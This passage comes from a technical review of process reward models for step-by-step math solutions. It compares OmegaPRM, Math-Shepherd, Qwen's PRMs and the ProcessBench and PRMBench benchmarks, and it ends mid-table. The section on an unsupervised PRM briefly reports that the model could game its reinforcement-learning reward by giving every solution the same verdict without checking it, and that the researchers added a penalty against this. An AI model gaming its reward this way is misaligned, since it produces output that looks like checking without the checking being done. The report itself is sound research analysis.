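0.5^(1 − v) × 0.9^(length in tokens / 500)

plus a bonus for prefixes that the search has rarely visited. Before the bonus, a wrong rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.76 if its prefix succeeds three times in four, and 0.54 if it succeeds once in four. The researchers reason that these are errors the model should have avoided, so a PRM that learns to detect them will be more useful.

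With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Binary search over 16 pieces reduces the work only by a factor of about four, so most of the difference must come from reusing rollouts. But many of OmegaPRM's labels share a question and the beginning of a solution, so the larger set contains less than 75 times as much information. The researchers trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.

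### OmegaPRM's results

Luo and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, including PRM800K, the public Math-Shepherd data, and their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with data produced by Gemini Pro. They used the reward models' scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions, multiplying the step scores to get each solution's weight. The solutions came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, and a version of Gemini Pro fine-tuned on mathematics.

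| Method | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Weighted by Math-Shepherd, public data | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Weighted by Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Weighted by PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Weighted by OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

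OmegaPRM had the highest accuracy in every column. On MATH500, Gemini Pro scores 51% with a single solution, 67.2% with a plain majority vote and 69.4% with OmegaPRM. The OmegaPRM paper's abstract reports the rise from 51% to 69.4%, but the PRM adds 2.2 of those 18.4 points to what majority voting achieves. For Gemma 2, it adds 3.5 of 15.9 points.

A weighted vote also tends to hide differences between reward models. If 40 of 64 solutions share a wrong answer and the other 24 are right, the right solutions need an average score more than 1.67 times as high to win. A moderately good PRM will often fail to overturn such a majority. In best-of-N, a single right solution with the top score is enough. As the number of samples grew, the results with the other three datasets moved back towards those of the plain vote, while OmegaPRM's stayed ahead.

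The closest comparison in the table is between OmegaPRM and the reimplemented Math-Shepherd. On MATH500, OmegaPRM leads by 2.2 points with Gemini Pro and 3.0 with Gemma 2. The labels in both datasets are estimates of rollout value, so this gap is not evidence about whether value is a better target than correctness. It reflects how the researchers gathered the data, including which solutions they labelled and probably how many labels they obtained with the same amount of compute.

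The comparison with PRM800K does involve a different target, but almost everything else differs too:

| | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd, MATH part | OmegaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Correctness | Rollout value, hard label | Rollout value, soft label |
| Labeller | Human annotators | Llemma 7B | Google's own models |
| Source of solutions | GPT-4 | Open models, 7B and 13B | Google's own models |
| Choice of solutions | Mostly convincing failures | Random samples | Failures from promising prefixes |
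| Size | 75,000 solutions, 800,000 labels | 270,000 solutions | 1.5 million labels |

The public Math-Shepherd data led PRM800K by 0.2 points in one column and trailed it in the other three, and the reimplementation trailed it in all four. If the training target decided the results, both sets of Math-Shepherd labels should also have beaten PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* reported a different outcome, with rollout labels winning on MATH.

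The results also cast some doubt on the mismatch explanation, because matching the training data to the generator was clearly not enough for success. The reimplemented data came from Gemini Pro, so it should have suited Gemini Pro's solutions better than data from GPT-4 or small open models, but on MATH500 it did no better than the public Math-Shepherd data and slightly worse than PRM800K. Its smaller size may have offset the better match, or the weighted vote may have hidden a real difference.

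The differences are small. OmegaPRM's lead over PRM800K is 1.8 points with Gemini Pro, or nine of the 500 problems, and one point with Gemma 2, or five problems. Whether a nine-problem lead could be chance depends on how often the two methods disagreed. If OmegaPRM alone was right on 13 problems and PRM800K alone on four, the lead would just reach significance at the 5% level in a standard paired test. With more disagreements in both directions, the same lead would not be significant. Luo and colleagues show how much the results vary across subsets of the 128 solutions sampled per problem, but this doesn't capture the uncertainty from having only 500 problems. OmegaPRM came first in all four columns, which is some reassurance, although the columns are not independent because each pair shares the same test problems.

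The Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM teams both call for a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels. Neither team measured first-error detection on a public benchmark with human labels. The Math-Shepherd team audited 160 steps, and the OmegaPRM team tested step accuracy on a small set of its own. The evidence for rollout labels therefore came almost entirely from final answers.

### Later tests of the same methods

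Even the selection results have been weaker with stronger generators. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tested the released 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM on solutions by Qwen2.5 14B. Using the PRM to choose the best of eight solutions gave an average of 71.9% over four mathematics benchmarks. This was slightly worse than the 72.7% from greedy decoding, in which the generator writes a single solution and picks the most likely token at each step.

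In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM under more equal conditions. They trained both PRMs from the same 7B Qwen mathematics model. For OmegaPRM, they generated a comparable amount of new data from the Math-Shepherd problems, using a Llemma 7B model as the completer. The table gives their best-of-64 results on MATH500.

| Generator | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | OmegaPRM |
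|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 65.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |

Math-Shepherd beat OmegaPRM with every generator. Across all tests with 8, 32 and 64 candidates, Math-Shepherd averaged 53.8%, majority voting 50.2% and OmegaPRM 46.1%. Math-Shepherd's advantage over majority voting was more than ten points with the weakest generator and disappeared with the strongest.

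This experiment departs from the original OmegaPRM setup in several ways. OmegaPRM had no official code, so Jia and colleagues used a third-party implementation. They also scored solutions by the minimum of the step scores for OmegaPRM and by the product for Math-Shepherd, although Luo and colleagues had used the product for OmegaPRM. Finally, Jia and colleagues picked the top solution instead of taking a weighted vote. Any of these changes could have lowered OmegaPRM's results. Still, if OmegaPRM's lead depends on the original models, scoring rule and vote, that lead is weak evidence that its labels are better in general.

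OmegaPRM was much worse than Math-Shepherd at picking answers, but it scored higher when Jia and colleagues tested both PRMs for first-error detection on ProcessBench. OmegaPRM had an average F1 score of 30.8 and Math-Shepherd 27.8. With a smaller Llama model as the base, the scores were 25.3 and 21.8. The researchers tuned a decision threshold for OmegaPRM on one part of the benchmark but did not tune one for Math-Shepherd, which may account for some of OmegaPRM's lead.

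## Benchmarks that test for the first wrong step

A PRM can be good at picking right answers and still be unable to tell where a solution goes wrong. Testing this requires solutions in which people have marked the mistakes, and for a long time there were few. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted only 90 suitable complete solutions in the PRM800K test data. Their benchmark, ProcessBench, has 3,400.

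### How ProcessBench works

The benchmark has 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two include problems up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions in each set end in the right answer. Models divide their text into paragraphs very differently, so the researchers removed all line breaks and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model insert new ones after each complete piece of reasoning.

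Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. They could consult reference solutions, because they had hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve. Three annotators began, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same result. The researchers discarded a solution if no three agreed, and about 30% of solutions dropped out during annotation. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed only 48% of the time. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most debatable cases, and a PRM may well do worse on ordinary solutions than its score suggests.

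One of the MATH problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses the false rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and it ends with 28 instead of 152. The right response is to name the third step. Only this first error counts, because the remaining two steps follow properly from it.

The definition of an error covers miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, as well as missing conditions or justifications. A missing justification often leaves the final answer unchanged, so rollouts would seldom reveal it.

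Some PRMs give a yes-or-no verdict on each step, and the first "no" is their answer. For PRMs that output a number instead, Zheng and colleagues took the threshold with the best result on the GSM8K part and applied it to all four parts. Later work has used other rules:

- Jia and colleagues tuned the threshold on the MATH part.
- *LSR-Ben* (2026), which tests first-error detection in logic and science, tunes it separately for each domain on held-out examples.
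- *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 throughout.

Small differences between scores from different papers therefore mean little.

### Two ways to get a low score

ProcessBench measures two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

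F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, so it stays close to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Math-Shepherd labels and tested it on Omni-MATH. The model found 4.0% of the errors and accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions, so its F1 is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / 99.0 = 7.7. An ordinary average would have been 49.5, close to the 50 that a model would get by approving everything.

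The table shows how differently models can fail on the same 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions. "Prompted" means a general language model was told to find the first error, with no special training for the task.

| Model | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 4.0 | 95.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 32.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| RLHFlow 8B (Mistral data), trained on rollout labels | 9.6 | 45.2 | 15.8 |
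| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on PRM800K | 29.8 | 86.3 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 |

The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels accepts nearly every solution, and the prompted Llama model reports an error in almost every sound one, so neither is useful for filtering out bad solutions. The Llama model scores 32.0% on flawed solutions, higher than the model trained on PRM800K, but some of its correct answers are probably luck, since many errors fall in the first few steps.

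The RLHFlow model, from an open-source project that roughly followed the Math-Shepherd method, misses most errors and rejects more than half of the sound solutions. It could still be wrongly flagging a much smaller share of individual steps. Sound Omni-MATH solutions average 7.4 steps, so a model that wrongly flags one sound step in ten would accept only about 46% of them (0.9 to the power of 7.4).

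### Released models compared by target

Zheng and colleagues tested the PRMs publicly available in late 2024 and one they had trained on PRM800K after removing the problems that also appear in ProcessBench. The table adds an outcome model tested by Zhang and colleagues and two weaker PRMs trained on PRM800K, whose scores come from Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. All figures are F1 scores.

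| Model | Target | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Rollout value | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | Rollout value | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | Rollout value | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B outcome model | Final answer | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
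| Llemma 7B | Correctness | 48.4 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 38.4 |
| ReasonEval 7B | Correctness | 41.0 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Correctness | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Every model trained on correctness labels has a higher average score than every model trained on rollout labels. Zheng and colleagues say this is because rollout labels depend on the model that produced them, and because many solutions with right answers contain wrong steps.

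The 25-point gap between Math-Shepherd and the best model trained on PRM800K overstates the effect of the target, though. The three PRMs trained on PRM800K differ by up to 18 points, and the weakest of them leads Math-Shepherd by only 7, so the underlying language model evidently matters a great deal. But the Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd labels averaged 28.9, slightly below the original Math-Shepherd model, even though Qwen is a better underlying model.

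The outcome model was trained to score complete solutions, so Zhang and colleagues cut each solution off after every step and had the model score each partial solution. Although it was trained without step labels, it beat all three PRMs trained on rollouts. Its score for an unfinished solution is arguably an estimate of value, since it was trained only to predict whether answers are right. If so, the low scores of the rollout-trained PRMs can't be due entirely to their training target. But the outcome model is also about ten times their size, and it still scores almost 18 points lower than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels.

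### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, took a different approach and manufactured the errors. They started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors of a specified type. The resulting 6,216 items have labels on all 83,456 steps, including those after the first error. There are nine categories in three groups:

- Simplicity: redundant steps and circular reasoning.
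- Soundness: false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity: missing conditions, subtly altered statements that look right, and a control category of different correct solutions to the same problem.

Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

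The altered solutions differ from natural ones in ways that matter for comparing targets. They average 13.4 steps, about twice as many as in ProcessBench, and the first error comes late, at step 7.8 on average. They can also recover from the inserted error in ways that a real solver might not. In one problem about a product of sines, GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, after which the solution returns to the product and gives the right answer, 1/8. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored the six steps of the detour between 72 and 79 out of 100. PRMBench counts all six as wrong, but the scores are sensible as estimates of the chance of reaching 1/8.

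A redundant step also counts as negative, even if it is true. Of the three targets, only progress gives no credit for such steps. Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on PRM800K scores 48.2 on the simplicity group, slightly worse than guessing. Pala and colleagues trained the same underlying model on human labels from the same dataset, but no longer counted neutral steps as positive. The simplest version of their model scored 62.8. They also filtered the labels on wrong steps, but the new treatment of neutral steps is the most likely cause of the higher score, because the largest gains were on circular and redundant steps.

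The overall PRMBench score combines an F1 score for finding wrong steps with an ordinary F1 score. Random guessing gets 50, which makes the scale much narrower than that of ProcessBench, so rankings on the two benchmarks are easier to compare than the gaps between scores.

| Model | Target | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Rollout value | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | Rollout value | 28.4 | 54.4 |
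| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | Rollout value | 26.6 | 54.2 |
| Llemma 7B | Correctness | 38.4 | 52.0 |
| ReasonEval 7B | Correctness | 41.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Correctness | 56.5 | 58.3 |

The two benchmarks agree only in part. The better models trained on PRM800K lead on both, but the Llemma model, which beat the two RLHFlow models by at least ten points on ProcessBench, scores below them on PRMBench. This is especially surprising because PRMBench should favour models trained on PRM800K, which may have been trained on the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from its PRMBench results for this reason, but this removes most of the comparison between human and rollout labels.

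Progress labels seem to do better than value labels on PRMBench. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its method, which favours steps that bring the model closer to the right answer, beat progress labels by 11% and rollout-value labels by 22%. This fits the benchmark's emphasis on redundancy, although the new method's largest gains were in soundness.

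One discrepancy is a reason not to read too much into any of these rankings. Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork in their main results and 36.2 in a later analysis, without explaining the difference. The 29-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst PRMs in the main results. In the later analysis, the model accepted only 30% of the correct steps and caught 80% of the wrong ones, so a stricter threshold could be the cause.

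### Prompted judges and newer PRMs

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, prompted to find the first error, had the highest average score in the original ProcessBench paper at 87.9, above every PRM tested. Among the other prompted models, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, GPT-4o 61.9 and Llama 3.3 70B 58.0. Small prompted models did very badly, with Qwen2.5 7B at 32.6 and Llama 3.1 8B at 5.1.

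Prompted judges have an advantage over most PRMs because they can reason at length before answering and see the whole solution. They can use a later contradiction or an absurd final answer to find an earlier mistake, whereas a PRM usually scores a step from only the problem and the steps up to that point. Judges' scores also depend on how much computation they get. QwQ scored 71.5 with a majority vote over eight attempts, but averaged only 49.1 with a single attempt under greedy decoding, less than the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human labels.

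Trained PRMs have since narrowed the gap to o1-mini. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues released models that reached 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, after training on data where rollouts and a judging model agreed. In May 2025, Pala and colleagues reached 69.5 with PathFinder-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on PRM800K. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses these predictions to score the step. Trained on PRM800K alone, it scored 65.2. A version without the separate error predictions scored 64.9, so most of the improvement over the earlier 56.5 must come from other changes, such as the revised labels.

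Progress since then is less clear. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduces a method that beats an ordinary supervised PRM trained in the same setup by 9.2%, but Qwen's PRM from January 2025 still has the best overall result in the paper's comparison. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

Some newer research tests prompted models on material other than written mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asks models to find the first error in records of software agents using tools. GPT-5.2 found it 58.3% of the time and GPT-5.2-Chat 61.1%. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) uses visual puzzles, on which GPT-5 reached 52.6% and the best model 62.3%. These are plain accuracies on different tasks, so they don't show that the newer models are worse than o1-mini. They suggest that finding the first error is still hard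 outside written mathematics.

### A PRM without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues showed in 2026 that a PRM can learn to detect errors without step labels or known final answers. Their method uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5 14B, assigns to verdicts on steps. To rate the hypothesis that the first error is at step 4, for example, they insert a plus sign after each of the first three steps and a minus sign after the fourth. They then add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to these signs. A higher total means the hypothesis is more plausible.

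The researchers rate about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the verdicts on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same language model, to propose error positions that get high joint ratings. The PRM can raise the total rating without checking the solutions by giving them all the same verdict, such as "no errors", because this makes the text look consistent. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when too many verdicts in a batch are "no errors" or "error in the first step".

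They compared the PRM with the same language model rating each solution separately.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The average rises from about 37 to 48. This is 8 points below the smaller Qwen model trained on human labels, but 17 points above Math-Shepherd, which needed known answers and many rollouts. Some of that lead comes from using a larger and newer language model. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to predict correctness without being given labels, provided that the underlying model can already judge steps to some extent.

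### Is the test fair to value models?

ProcessBench measures correctness, so a perfect value model could fail it. If a solver has a 30% chance of success on a hard problem until a wrong step lowers it to 5%, a perfect value model with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first step, even though that step is correct. On an easy problem, a wrong step might lower the chance from 95% to 65%, and the model would flag nothing.

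The results show signs of this problem. The RLHFlow model trained on Mistral data accepts fewer sound solutions as the problems get harder: 99% on GSM8K, 72% on MATH, and 43% and 45% on the two olympiad-level sets. The Qwen model trained on PRM800K only falls from 95% to 86%. This difference would be expected if the RLHFlow model's scores reflect difficulty as well as errors. But that can't fully explain the weakness of rollout labels, because the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels misses errors even though it accepts at least 94% of sound solutions on every set.

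A better threshold helps only a little. Zheng and colleagues also used the test answers to choose the best possible threshold for each of two Skywork PRMs on each set. The larger model's score rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. However, each threshold still applied to every problem in its set, although the problems vary in difficulty.

Looking at changes in the score is a more natural way to find errors with a value model. In the invented example, a rule that flags any drop of more than 0.2 finds the wrong step in both problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tries such a rule, among others, when it tests outcome-trained models on ProcessBench. The rule subtracts the score before a step from the score after it, and the paper picks the rule and threshold that work best on GSM8K. Using the difference in scores turns a value model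 into a measure of progress without retraining it. The rule still misses errors that the solver can easily repair, and it can flag sound steps that make the rest of the problem harder to solve.

Whether ProcessBench is fair therefore depends on what a PRM is for. If someone uses rollout labels as a cheap substitute for human judgements, the low scores fairly measure how poor a substitute they are. If the PRM is meant to guide a search, its scores should be compared with the success rates of fresh rollouts from the solver it guides. A PRM trained to judge correctness could do just as badly on that test, because it should score a flawless first step near 1 even if the solver will probably fail.

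## Qwen's comparison of rollout, judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team first trained PRMs the usual way, on rollout labels for about three million solutions. These PRMs picked answers slightly worse than a majority vote did, and they located errors much worse than a PRM trained on the far smaller PRM800K. The team therefore trained the same language model separately on labels from several sources and tested each resulting PRM with best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. They published the comparison in January 2025, and the July 2025 version in the *Findings* of the ACL has the same main results.

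### Four training sets for one model

All four PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single score, and they trained this score at the end of each step. The training sets were:

- Rollout labels for 860,000 solutions by Qwen models. Newer Qwen mathematics models ran eight rollouts from every step, and a step counted as wrong only if all eight failed.
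- Judge labels for the same 860,000 solutions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters.
- Human labels for 264,000 samples from PRM800K, after the researchers had removed overlaps with the test problems.
- Rollout labels for the 440,000 solutions in the public Math-Shepherd data.

The judge received the problem and the solution, split into numbered paragraphs. It was told to analyse the paragraphs one by one, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error after explaining it and suggesting a correction. The prompt did not include the right answer, which rollout labelling requires. Rollouts also require generating more text, since a solution with eight steps needs 64 continuations but only one review from the judge.

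### Opposite rankings on the two tests

For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad mathematics. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. Other ways of combining step scores change the ranking of the PRMs.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
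|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same solutions | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | 66.2 | – |

The first three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests, but the differences in best-of-8 are tiny. In the July version, Zhang and colleagues call human annotation substantially inferior on best-of-8, although it is only one point behind their own rollout labels and ahead of the Math-Shepherd data. Most of that point comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, which has 272 university-level science and mathematics problems. The PRM trained on rollouts scored 41.9% there and the one trained on human labels 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems. The average gap on the other six benchmarks is 0.4 points.

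All four PRMs also scored below the majority vote. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems, so a perfect selector would have beaten the vote by 8.5 points. None of the labels produced a useful selector in this test, so the order among them means little. Further tests also found little difference between the PRMs trained on human and Math-Shepherd labels. The Math-Shepherd PRM was ahead by 0.1 points with a 72-billion-parameter generator and behind by 0.3 with 64 candidates from the smaller generator. On ProcessBench, however, the same two PRMs are almost 28 points apart.

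The ProcessBench averages conceal a strong effect of difficulty:

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Qwen's rollout labels gave the best result on GSM8K. The PRM trained on them found 62.3% of the errors, compared with 53.1% for human labels and 44.0% for the judge's labels, and it still accepted 91.2% of the sound solutions. But on Omni-MATH it found only 12.1% of the errors and rejected almost half of the sound solutions, and on OlympiadBench it rejected 59% of the sound solutions.

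The scores seem to reflect difficulty as well as errors, as with one of the RLHFlow models. Eight failed rollouts in a row almost certainly indicate a mistake if the problem is grade-school level, but an olympiad problem may simply be too hard for the model to finish. ProcessBench sets the threshold on GSM8K and keeps it for the harder sets, which may have made the collapse look worse.

The PRM trained on the judge's labels had the opposite weakness. It accepted 95% to 99% of sound solutions on every set but missed most errors, even on GSM8K. Its 6.4-point lead over the PRM trained on rollout labels comes entirely from the harder problems. It was 13 points behind on GSM8K's grade-school problems, 2 ahead on MATH, and 20 and 16 ahead on the two olympiad-level sets. Which labels did better in this experiment therefore depends on the mix of problems.

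### What differs besides the labels

The fairest comparison is between the rollout and judge runs, because they use the same solutions, but they differ in labeller as well as target. The judge is about ten times the size of the PRM, so the PRM also learns some of the judge's skill at checking mathematics from its labels. When prompted directly, the judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, while the PRM trained on its labels scores 46.5. Another Qwen model, the same size as the judge but specialised in solving mathematics problems, scores 45.5 as a prompted judge. If that model had supplied the correctness labels, they might have done no better than rollouts.

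However, a difference in model size probably doesn't fully explain why the judge did better than the rollouts. Some of the completers in Qwen's data were as large as the judge, and every rollout label also had the advantage of using the known answer.

The human labels are fewer than the rollout and judge labels, cover only MATH problems, and were made on solutions from GPT-4. Most of these differences should have been a handicap on a benchmark of Qwen and Llama solutions that includes olympiad problems, yet the model trained on human labels scored ten points above the next best. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human labels generalise better to hard problems. The choice of solutions is another possible cause, because PRM800K consists largely of convincing but wrong solutions, which may be better training material for error detection than ordinary ones, whoever labels them.

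The sample counts are not quite comparable either. PRM800K contains about 75,000 solutions, so the 264,000 samples cannot all be distinct solutions. Presumably many of them share their opening steps, because the annotators often labelled several candidates for the next step. If so, the model trained on human labels achieved its results with even less distinct data than the sample count suggests.

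Results differed widely even between two training sets that both used rollout labels. Qwen's own set beat the Math-Shepherd data by 11.2 points of F1, almost twice the gap between rollouts and the judge. The researchers attribute this to more data, since their set is about twice as large. That explanation conflicts with their earlier trial, in which three million solutions with rollout labels gave an F1 of 40.2, practically the same as 860,000 did. The gain more likely came from the stronger completers or from the different problems and solutions.

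### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollout and judge labels mark the same step as the first error.

Suppose the third step of a solution contains a mistake, and 8, 7, 2 and 0 of eight rollouts succeed after steps 1 to 4. The rollout labels place the first error at step 4, because two rollouts from step 3 corrected the mistake. If the judge places it at step 3, the filter drops the solution. The filter also drops a flawless solution to a very hard problem if all eight rollouts fail from some step and the judge finds no error. It can therefore remove solutions with false positive or false negative rollout labels, provided the judge is right.

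When the judge and the rollouts agree on where the error is, the label is more likely to be right, because independent mistakes seldom fall on the same wrong position. In an invented example, the judge finds the true location 60% of the time and the rollouts 45% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over five other positions. Both would be right in 27% of cases, and they would agree on a wrong position in 4.4%. The filter would keep 31% of the solutions, and 86% of those would have the right label. Real mistakes are less independent. If a flawed step does not affect the final answer, the rollouts will usually reach the correct answer anyway, and if the judge also misses the flaw, the two will agree on a wrong label.

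About 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions (40%) survived Qwen's filter, which compared an estimate of value with a judgement of correctness. *Athena* filtered labels in a similar way, but it compared a weak completer with a strong one, both of which estimate value.

| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
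| Consensus | 350,000 | 65.7 | 46.3 |

Filtering raised the F1 of the rollout data by six points, to the level of the judge's labels on the full set. Zhang and colleagues stress that this took only 40% of the data. But only the PRM training used less data, because they had to run both the rollouts and the judge on all 860,000 solutions to find the 350,000 they kept.

The filter helped much more with the larger set. It reduced the three million solutions to 1.5 million, and the PRM trained on these reached an F1 of 66.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.2%. Going from 350,000 to 1.5 million solutions with filtered labels raised F1 by 20 points, whereas going from 860,000 to three million with unfiltered rollout labels had brought no improvement. This suggests that more data helps only once the labels are clean enough, although the larger set may also have contained better solutions, since the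 researchers used newer models for it.

The rollouts' contribution to this success is less clear. When the rollouts and the judge agree on the first error, they give identical labels, because every earlier step is labelled correct, the step itself is labelled wrong, and the researchers delete everything after it. A PRM trained on hard labels after filtering is therefore trained on the judge's correctness labels, for a subset of solutions that the rollouts helped to choose. On the smaller set, this selection did no better than keeping all of the judge's labels. The paper has no run trained on the judge's labels for all three million solutions. If such a run reached an F1 of 66.5, it would mean that the rollouts were unnecessary.

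The PRM trained on the 1.5 million filtered solutions scores five points higher on ProcessBench than the judge, with a tenth of the parameters. The rollouts may explain this gain, since filtering for agreement with them could have removed many of the judge's mistakes. But the PRM could also have outperformed the judge simply by averaging out the noise in the judge's labels over many examples.

### The released models

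Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for their two released PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. They labelled steps with eight rollouts, filtered the solutions with the 72-billion-parameter judge and trained on hard labels. They do not report the final amount of data or explain why the smaller model scores seven points higher on ProcessBench than the model trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions.

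The table compares the released PRMs with the majority vote and Qwen's outcome model. The best-of-64 test uses a partly different set of six benchmarks.

| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 7B generator | Best-of-8, 72B generator | Best-of-64, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
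| Outcome model, 72B | 38.9 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |

The 7B PRM detects errors much better than the PRM trained on unfiltered rollouts. On Omni-MATH, it found 55.2% of the errors and accepted 83.0% of the sound solutions, compared with 12.1% and 54.4%. It also beat majority vote on all seven best-of-8 benchmarks when a 7B model generated the solutions. It fell slightly behind majority vote when the generator was ten times as large, and also when there were 64 candidates.

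The 72B PRM has twice the F1 of the outcome model at detecting errors, but the two are about equally good at picking answers, even though the outcome model learned only from final answers. The outcome model's lead in best-of-64 depends on AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, of which it got 11 right and the PRM seven. Without AIME24, the PRM would be ahead by about one point.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) takes Qwen's 7B model, which it calls the previous best on ProcessBench, and trains it further on about 563,000 examples. The labels come only from a judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The method doesn't label solutions the PRM is already confident about, which cut annotation costs by 47%. The paper mistakenly says that Qwen's filter removed 40% of the data, when that is the share it kept.

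### How many rollouts must succeed?

Hard labels usually mark a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from one to eight successes on the three million unfiltered solutions, which had eight rollouts per step.

| Successes needed for a positive label | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 40.2 |
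| 3 | 65.0 | 39.0 |
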